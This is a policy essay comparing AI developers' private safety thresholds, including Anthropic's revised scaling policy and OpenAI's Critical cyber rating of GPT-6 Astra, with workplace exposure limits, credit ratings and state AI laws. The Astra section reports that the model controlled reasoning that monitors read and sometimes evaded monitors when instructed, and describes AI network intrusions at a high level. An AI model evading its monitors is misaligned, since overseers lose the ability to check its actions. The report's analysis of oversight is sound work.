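Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it removed the lower threshold.

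Anthropic reworded the remaining threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. It also conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

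In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but critics disputed this. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, after that report, Anthropic could not confidently deny that the pace had doubled.

The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because METR's estimate concerned research with a newer internal model, and faster research is not the same as faster overall progress. Anthropic's threshold requires the overall pace to be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. A company could get 1.9 times as much from its research and still not meet the threshold. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether the threshold has been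 met, because Anthropic holds most of the data and decides what the normal pace would have been.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can also change what happens when it is crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

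Anthropic's earlier promise was already weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second widened the exception.

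Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite mainly to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The ten companies in the earlier example faced the same incentive, except that Anthropic had made its promise before the other nine agreed to anything.

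Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time one ends.

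Some of the safeguards planned for later thresholds also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model. It judged that this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic added that such help was unlikely to come soon, because the US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

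Williams and Freund also mention that a company has a strong incentive to decide it hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would force a pause. A milder consequence might produce more honest ratings, but the dispute over Mythos 5.2 suggests that it hasn't ended suspicion about them.

The critics complained mainly about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Williams and Freund, who were less severe, had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an open retreat to a promise it would not keep. But they worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's framework, would copy the retreat without the new reporting duties that came with it.

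Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also publish a list of safety goals and its progress on them. It has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. However, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it.

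The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against even one careless rival, the scenario Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

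Anthropic's strictest commitments, like an AILuminate grade, depend on how other developers behave. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

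If each developer can relax its thresholds because another has, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a written rule. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, with no exception for cases where a competitor had relaxed its thresholds. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise.

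Developers sometimes strengthen their frameworks as well as weaken them. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches one of the company's critical levels. The same update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have nevertheless suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

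### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer declaring that its model had crossed one of the highest thresholds the developer had set. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first, described earlier, is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

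Neither condition includes a numerical cutoff, and people disagreed about the threshold before OpenAI applied it to Astra. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts believed an earlier model, GPT-5.6, had already crossed the threshold, though OpenAI had rated it only High. One explanation for the rating was that the threshold might require a more serious type of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if the break-in didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

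OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it set out stricter controls without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical.

The evidence included Astra's perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

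The results of an outside test were more mixed. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Whether Astra could defeat "many" hardened systems therefore depended on how hardened a system had to be to count.

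The rating delayed Astra but did not stop it. Before internal work could continue, it had to meet controls that included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's files. OpenAI also postponed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A two-week pause in some training, which also affected Astra, followed the Hugging Face break-in, not the rating. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to testers.

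OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Its framework forbids deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past other layers, such as automatic filters and monitoring.

OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. Another developer with the same results might reasonably have waited longer, and the framework has no fixed refusal rate that would show which of them was right.

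AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave the rating stronger outside support. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It told the models to take control of the network's research section and gave them no further help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

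The test fits the second condition for Critical well, because the models received only a goal and had to invent their own methods. AISI concluded that both models could compromise a more secure network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so an attacker with the same abilities would not need much money.

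The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they can reach internal systems than of whether they could carry out a complete attack from outside.

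The result is also weak evidence about the released product, which had its safeguards on. AISI published it three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to influence the release, though it could still support the rating.

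## Why private thresholds outlast the interim

OpenAI can rewrite its Critical threshold whenever it chooses, but a private threshold becomes much harder to change once other people have built equipment, contracts or laws around it. It can then last for decades after a government takes responsibility for the same risk.

This can happen in three ways:

1. The private number stays in use, whatever the law requires.
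2. A government copies the number into law and then can't update it.
3. A government writes a law that follows whatever the private body decides next.

A threshold often stays in use because changing it costs money now, while the benefits come later or go to someone else. Suppose a factory dilutes solvent vapour with fans sized to keep the air at 500 parts per million (ppm). If the factory still releases the same amount of solvent, meeting a limit of 50 ppm requires ten times as much fresh air. Its supply contracts and training courses may also mention the 500 ppm limit. Even people who doubt the threshold may keep using it if nobody has published another.

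A threshold copied from a private body persists when officials can adopt it quickly but change it only slowly. They may need years to gather evidence for a replacement, and opponents can then sue.

A law that follows a private body's thresholds avoids this delay. But officials who rely on someone else's judgement have less reason to develop their own, so they may have no alternative if the private body is wrong.

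Limits on chemicals in American workplaces have lasted in all three ways.

### How OSHA got its limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published exposure limits, which it calls Threshold Limit Values, since the 1940s. Each is a concentration in air that the society believes nearly all workers can breathe daily for a whole career without harm.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) needed limits to enforce as soon as it opened. Congress gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without the usual hearings. The government already applied the ACGIH's 1968 list to its own contractors, so the list qualified as an existing federal standard. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits from the list and about 25 from the American Standards Association, according to its *Chemical Management and Permissible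 Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

Congress expected OSHA to keep improving these limits as knowledge grew, but it set an expiry date only for the two-year power, not for the limits themselves.

To replace a limit, OSHA has to show that workers face a significant risk at the existing level, that the new limit would substantially reduce it, and that the affected industries have the technology to comply and can afford to. The Supreme Court imposed the significant-risk test in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's attempt to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. OSHA had evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, and nobody had established a safe level, but OSHA hadn't shown that the risk at 10 ppm was significant. The Court suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could be significant. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant.

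The limits that OSHA copied from private bodies in 1971 are unusually durable because OSHA must prove that each one is dangerous before tightening it. It did not have to prove that they were safe when it adopted them.

### One solvent on two lists

Private and public thresholds can diverge widely, as they have for the solvent n-hexane. The body converts it into a compound that damages the nerves of the hands and feet, causing numbness and then weakness. Symptoms may take months to appear, so a worker can be badly affected before anyone notices.

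Lanska (1999) recounts in *Limitations of occupational air contaminant standards, as exemplified by the neurotoxin N-hexane* that the ACGIH set its first value for n-hexane at 500 ppm in the 1940s. Outbreaks of nerve disease among workers followed from the 1960s. Studies from 1967 and 1970 found nerve damage at exposures as low as 210 ppm, according to *n-HEXANE*, an extract from OSHA's 1989 rule republished by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. OSHA nevertheless adopted 500 ppm in 1971 because that was the number on the ACGIH's 1968 list.

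| Period | ACGIH value | OSHA limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1970 | 500 ppm | OSHA did not yet exist |
| 1971 to 1975 | 500 ppm | 500 ppm |
| 1976 to 1988 | 100 ppm, later 50 ppm | 500 ppm |
| 1989 to March 1993 | 50 ppm | 50 ppm |
| Since March 1993 | 50 ppm | 500 ppm |

Both numbers are averages over an eight-hour day. If a worker spends two hours cleaning parts in air with 900 ppm of hexane and six hours nearby at 300 ppm, the average is:

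(2 × 900 + 6 × 300) ÷ 8 = 450 ppm.

This is legal under the federal limit, although it is nine times the ACGIH's value and more than twice the lowest level at which those early studies found nerve damage.

OSHA's *HEXANE (N-HEXANE)*, a reference page updated in June 2022, still lists the federal limit as 500 ppm. NIOSH recommends 50 ppm, and California, which runs its own workplace safety programme, enforces 50 ppm. A factory in Texas, where the federal limit applies, can therefore expose its workers to ten times as much hexane as one in California. Even 50 ppm may be too high, since Lanska cites reports of nerve damage near and below that level.

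A private body can revise a threshold without Congress or the courts, but nothing forces it to. The ACGIH was faster than OSHA but still took about 30 years to lower its own value, and almost as long to change its value for asbestos. In *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, Egilman and Reinert found that the asbestos value was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed. Critics attacked it between 1946 and 1968, but the ACGIH republished the same number every year and did not change it until 1971.

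### The 1989 update

By 1988 OSHA had completed standards for 24 substances under the full procedure, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, it would have needed about 300 years to regulate the 428 substances it then proposed to cover in a single rule.

To keep the job manageable, OSHA considered only chemicals for which the ACGIH's current list had a new or stricter value. It discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms about the cost. The final rule, issued in January 1989, lowered 212 limits and set limits for 164 substances that had none. It left 51 unchanged and raised one, for carbon dioxide. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

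Industry groups and unions both sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the main union federation, argued that the same shortcuts had produced limits that were too weak. Together, they challenged only 23 of the 428 limits.

In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down OSHA's entire rule. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia), the court accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once but required each limit to "stand independently" on its own evidence. OSHA had usually summarised a few studies, then set a limit without estimating the risk or explaining how it chose the level.

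The judges found errors that made some limits too strict and others too lax. The limit for bismuth telluride seemed to come from one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. For vinyl bromide, which causes cancer, OSHA's new limit would have left a risk of 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, 40 times the level the agency normally treats as clearly significant. OSHA said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis.

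The government didn't appeal to the Supreme Court, and OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits on 23 March 1993. The unions that had sued for stronger limits therefore ended up with weaker ones. *Air Contaminants* (1993), OSHA's notice restoring the 1971 limits, described many of them as out of date and not protective enough. Only the new limit for grain dust survived, through a separate settlement.

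The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She wanted the court to send only the disputed limits back to OSHA, which would have kept 405 of the 428 in force. But the court objected mainly to OSHA's method, which the agency had used for nearly all the limits, so her remedy would have kept many limits with the same defect.

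### What remains in force

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much smaller list. It identified 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then studied seven in detail. After several years it gave up. For some of the seven, exposures had already fallen or companies had voluntarily brought them down to safe levels. For others, a full study of technology and costs would have taken too much of the agency's budget.

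The failure came despite broad support for updating the limits. At a meeting in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully backed OSHA's plan for doing it. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also supported an update in 2011. Even when people agree that a limit is wrong, it stays in force until they agree on how to choose a new one.

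By its own count, OSHA has set new limits under the full procedure for only 16 substances since 1970, and has written standards without limits for another 13. In 2014 it had limits for about 470 substances, while the industry estimated that about 8,300 chemicals were sold in significant amounts.

OSHA now describes many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate" but still enforces them. It publishes them in a table beside the stricter figures from California, NIOSH and the ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using those figures instead. When the table first appeared, OSHA's head, David Michaels, warned that meeting the agency's "antiquated" limits would not guarantee workers' safety, Safety News Alert reported in *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits*.

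The private list therefore still matters alongside the law that copied it. Chemical suppliers must print the ACGIH's value on their safety data sheets next to OSHA's limit, so a hygienist checking the sheet for hexane will see the ACGIH's 50 ppm and OSHA's 500 ppm. Many large companies also set internal limits. The ACGIH keeps revising its list and adopted values for six chemicals in spring 2026 (ACGIH, 2026).

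Even federal agencies disagree about which number to use. In the early 2010s a federal advisory council, in FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor*, compared their policies:

- The State Department and the Army used the ACGIH's value whenever it was stricter than OSHA's.
- The Department of Energy did the same for its contractors, but with the ACGIH's 2005 edition.
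- The Navy gave priority to OSHA's 1989 limits, which the court had struck down about 20 years earlier.

The Department of Energy repeated OSHA's mistake of 1971 on a smaller scale, since a rule that cites one edition of the ACGIH values goes out of date with that edition. The council found that between 1968 and 2011 the ACGIH lowered more than 200 of its values and raised about six. An old edition is therefore likely to be too lenient, so delay in updating the rule mostly harms workers.

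British Columbia's law follows the ACGIH's list of exposure limits, with a table of exceptions for substances that need separate treatment. In June 2025 WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety agency, removed several exceptions, and the ACGIH's values became the legal limits for those substances, including 5 ppm for the solvent cumene. This keeps the law current, but it also means that a change made by a private society in another country can bind employers in the province.

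### Industry influence on the ACGIH's values

How much it matters that OSHA copied the list depends partly on how good the list was. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, two independent health consultants, examined the society's published explanations for its values. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, judged that unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 substances, more than a sixth of the list. For 15 of those, the society cited nothing else. The pair accepted that other experts would have drawn up slightly different lists. (Some later critics overstated the finding by writing that all 104 values rested on unpublished claims alone.)

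Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this material. Some of it was never written down, because companies had passed it on by telephone. The society's explanation might then contain only a sentence about "industrial experience", so other scientists could not check how many workers a company had examined or what it had looked for.

From the early 1970s, company scientists also helped run the process. A Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, and a DuPont hygienist, James Morgan, were primarily responsible for drafting the values for several of their own employers' products. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who had long served on the committee, complained about this when he retired in 1975. He said volunteers had found ethylene glycol intolerable within minutes or even seconds at 100 ppm, the value an industry representative had apparently recommended.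 He also wrote that companies often recommended values much higher than the levels at which they took action in their own plants.

Before 1971 the federal government didn't regulate hazards in most workplaces, and companies had done most of the measuring. The committee therefore depended on companies for data but couldn't make them share unfavourable findings. In 1969 its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic" and complained that companies kept their studies to themselves.

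A high value also helped manufacturers in court. If a worker sued, the chemical's maker could argue that it had expected exposures to stay below the ACGIH's value and so could not have foreseen any harm. Castleman and Ziem call this the "TLV defense". The defense gave companies a reason to keep an old value even if they had already installed better equipment.

### Were the values really thresholds?

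Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested the ACGIH's values against the society's own evidence in *But They Are Not Thresholds*. They collected the studies of people that the ACGIH had cited in 1976 and kept those that reported both the exposure and the number of people affected. This left 158 groups exposed to 70 substances. Among people exposed at or below the ACGIH's value, 17% had been affected. A similar check of the 1986 edition gave 14%.

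These averages combine very different effects. In 1976 irritation affected 53% of the people in studies of irritants, while other damage to health affected about 15% of the people in studies of such damage. Many of the groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and some symptoms were as mild as a slightly irritated nose. Some people might also have had symptoms without any exposure. The figures are therefore poor estimates of the danger in a typical workplace, but they are hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly all workers.

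Roach and Rappaport also found that the values matched the exposures in the cited studies much better than they matched the harm. In the 1986 edition, the measured exposures accounted for 61% of the variation in the values. They concluded that the committee had tended to choose levels that industry could already achieve. Some of the match may have arisen because factories that aim for a published limit tend to have exposures close to it. But achievability would also explain why many values fell as technology improved.

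The society's defenders replied that people had misunderstood the values. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee in 1988, described them as recommendations based on health and published science. The assumption was that most people had a safe level of exposure, but that some unusually sensitive workers might still fall ill. Stokinger argued that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm while exposures stayed at or below the values.

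Neither reply fully answers the critics. Unpublished company data had been important for many of the values. The society had meanwhile cut its value for benzene from 100 ppm to 10 ppm and for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5 ppm, and Roach and Rappaport asked why such cuts were necessary if the earlier values had protected nearly everyone.

ACGIH has a stronger defence against blame for what OSHA did. Its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* describes the values as guidelines for trained hygienists, "not regulatory or consensus standards" and "not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions". A hygienist can take account of a pregnant worker or a twelve-hour shift, whereas an inspector enforcing a 50 ppm limit usually has to treat 49 ppm as legal and 51 ppm as a violation. ACGIH also says that it considers only health, so a government should study costs and technology before it adopts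 a value. OSHA had no time to do this in 1971.

### Was there another list?

OSHA defended its use of the ACGIH's list in 1989 by arguing that no other list was ready for a rule covering so many chemicals. *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) disputed this by comparing the list with NIOSH's recommendations. It counted 98 substances for which NIOSH considered OSHA's planned limits too weak. NIOSH had numerical recommendations for 50 of them, all stricter than OSHA's planned limits.

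In the median case, OSHA's limit was 2.5 times as high as NIOSH's. The average was 71 times as high because of a few extreme cases, such as the 1,000-fold gap for some chromium compounds. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations, because the ACGIH had no value for them.

NIOSH agreed with OSHA's proposals for 277 chemicals, so the two agencies disagreed on a minority of the list. Some of NIOSH's own figures were old, and it didn't ask OSHA to adopt all of them. The ACGIH's list was probably the most convenient starting point, as OSHA claimed, but OSHA could have used NIOSH's figures to correct it. Instead, OSHA left NIOSH out of the project and settled on the ACGIH's list. NIOSH had to ask to take part, and OSHA later gave it six weeks to comment on the initial proposals. Robinson and colleagues supported the attempt to regulate many chemicals together and objected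 mainly to the choice of list.

### Credit ratings and how Congress removed them

American financial regulators had a different problem, because many of their rules depended on private judgements that could change from day to day. A credit rating is a firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rule on how much capital a stockbroking firm must hold against possible losses.

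When a firm calculates its capital under this rule, it deducts part of the value of each bond it owns, in case the price falls. By the 2000s the deduction was 2% to 9% for bonds that at least two recognised agencies rated "investment grade", and 15% for most others. For $10 million of bonds due in seven years, the deduction was $700,000 with those ratings and $1.5 million without them.

Regulators went on to use ratings in rules for banks, money market funds and many other businesses. Ratings cost regulators little to use, and the agencies updated them without any new rulemaking. But the SEC also decided which agencies' ratings counted, and for most of the next 30 years it recognised only a handful of agencies. A new agency found it hard to attract customers without recognition, which was itself hard to gain without customers. The rules thus helped preserve the shortage of alternatives that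 had made ratings attractive.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the rules allowed banks and funds to treat those securities as very safe. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its rules within a year and replace references to credit ratings with its own standard of creditworthiness.

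The markets were so used to ratings that a related change in the Act caused trouble immediately. It made rating agencies easier to sue over ratings that appeared in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. But SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to disclose those ratings. New public offerings of these securities stalled until the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the requirement, at first for six months and then indefinitely.

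Removing the references to ratings took much longer than Congress had planned. In 2012, banking regulators changed the main rule on which bonds a national bank may buy. The SEC changed its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and its rule for money market funds in 2015. It did not remove ratings from Regulation M, which restricts trading during securities offerings, until June 2023, almost 13 years after the Act.

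No single measure could replace ratings everywhere. National banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower has an "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments. For securities backed by pools of loans, bank capital rules use a formula based partly on how many of the loans are in trouble and how much loss other investors would absorb first. Regulation M's new threshold is a chance of default below 0.055% over the next year, which firms estimate with a financial model.

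The SEC kept the brokers' lower deductions but now lets each firm decide, under written policies that examiners can inspect, whether a bond carries only minimal credit risk. This ended automatic reliance on rating agencies. But a firm with $10 million of seven-year bonds can free $800,000 of capital by deciding that they qualify, so it has an incentive to judge them leniently.

Financial regulators still had an advantage over OSHA because Congress had already ordered them to remove references to credit ratings. They did not have to prove, one rule at a time, that relying on ratings was dangerous. OSHA has never had an equivalent order to replace its 1971 limits.

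Ratings have also remained in use after their removal from federal rules. Banks and brokers may still consult them as one source of evidence, and many investment funds have contracts that use ratings to limit what they can buy. Section 939A doesn't bind the states, whose insurance regulators still use ratings to help decide how much capital insurers must hold against many of their bonds.

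## How law takes up a private threshold

A private threshold can gain legal effect by four main routes, which differ mostly in who controls the number. For example, OSHA copied the ACGIH's numbers into its own rules, so only OSHA could change the legal limits afterwards. The SEC's rules followed whatever the rating agencies decided, so a rating agency could change a rule's effect immediately and without anyone's approval.

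| Route | What the government does | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Writes the number into a statute or regulation | The government |
| Incorporation by reference | Cites the private standard and makes it binding | The government if the law cites a fixed edition, the private body if it cites the current one |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Lets a court consider whether the defendant met the private standard | The private body, but the court decides whether meeting it was enough |
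| Publish and follow | Orders each firm to state its own thresholds and keep to them | The firm |

### Fixed and current editions

American fire and electrical codes mostly became law through incorporation by reference. The National Fire Protection Association issues a new edition of its electrical code every three years, and states and cities choose which edition to adopt, often with amendments. An electrician who works in two states may have to follow different editions of the code.

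Federal agencies also have to cite a fixed edition of a standard. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, a later revision has no legal force until the agency adopts it. This keeps officials in control but lets the law fall behind newer editions, as it did with workplace exposure limits.

Private bodies usually sell their standards, so people may have to pay to read a law that binds them. The fire association and two other standards bodies sued a non-profit, Public.Resource.Org, for posting their standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the non-profit on standards that governments had made law.

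A law that cites the current edition of a private standard stays up to date, but it lets unelected people change the law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, fix maximum hours for every mine. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers' interests could conflict with those of the companies they bound.

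Four years later the Court accepted a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved them. In 2025 it upheld a similar arrangement, in which a private company helps calculate what telecoms firms owe to a subsidy fund and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. A private body can therefore recommend a number to a federal agency, provided the agency decides.

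State constitutions can also prevent a private body from changing the law. Pennsylvania used to limit some injured workers' benefits to 500 weeks if a doctor rated their impairment below 50% using the most recent edition of the American Medical Association's guides. The fourth edition was current when legislators passed this rule in 1996, but a doctor later used the sixth to rate one worker, Mary Ann Protz, at 10%. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck down the rule, partly because the association could rewrite its guides whenever and however it liked. In 2018 the legislature passed a new rule that names the sixth edition and sets the cut-off at 35%.

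Pennsylvania's legislators had chosen the 50% cut-off themselves, but the association controlled the measure, so a stricter edition could push workers below the cut-off without anyone amending the law. The same could happen with an AI law that required a fixed score on a privately owned test, because the owner could make the test easier or harder.

### Why following industry practice does not settle negligence

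A court can take account of a private threshold even if no legislature has adopted it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and other firms' practices are evidence of what is reasonable. The leading American case on how much weight to give this evidence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. A radio station had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies didn't supply one, so the owner could say it had followed industry practice.

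The appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand noted that a reliable receiver cost little and could have warned the crews in time to take shelter. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". The case was formally about the tugs' seaworthiness, but courts have applied its reasoning widely in negligence cases.

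In a later case, in 1947, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if:

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss from that accident. Suppose every AI developer uses a safety filter that meets an industry threshold. A better filter would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would save an average of 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million a year, so a developer that did without it could be negligent despite meeting the threshold. If the better filter cost $8 million, the developer would have a good defence.

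Courts have rejected numerical thresholds too. In the early 1970s, eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 of them had it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's supreme court held two doctors negligent for following this practice with a woman who had lost much of her sight by age 32. The test was cheap and harmless. The decision is unusual because courts normally defer to doctors about medical practice. The state's legislature soon tried to reverse it.

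Failing to meet a private threshold probably hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps. An injured person can point to competitors that met the threshold, which makes it hard for the defendant to argue that meeting it was impractical. A defendant that met the threshold still has to persuade the court that it was high enough.

### Laws that bind developers to their own thresholds

The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 let shipowners decide where to paint the load-line disc, an early example of a law that told firms to choose their own threshold. Three American states now have AI laws with a similar structure, but these require much more explanation from firms.

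California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds.

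SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Act therefore sets the severity part of a risk threshold, but it gives no figure for probability and leaves that to developers.

Only the Legislature can change the 10^26 figure, though a state department will review the definitions every year and recommend updates. A developer can change its own thresholds at any time, but if the change is material it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks the law. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the Act.

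This gives a voluntary promise some legal force. A developer that skipped a test it had promised to run could face a penalty, where before it would have faced only criticism. But a developer that found the test inconvenient could remove it from the framework before skipping it and explain why.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also combines a public threshold of 10^26 operations with thresholds that developers choose. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator or court, rather than the developer, would have made the final decision about what risk was unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act much closer to California's law.

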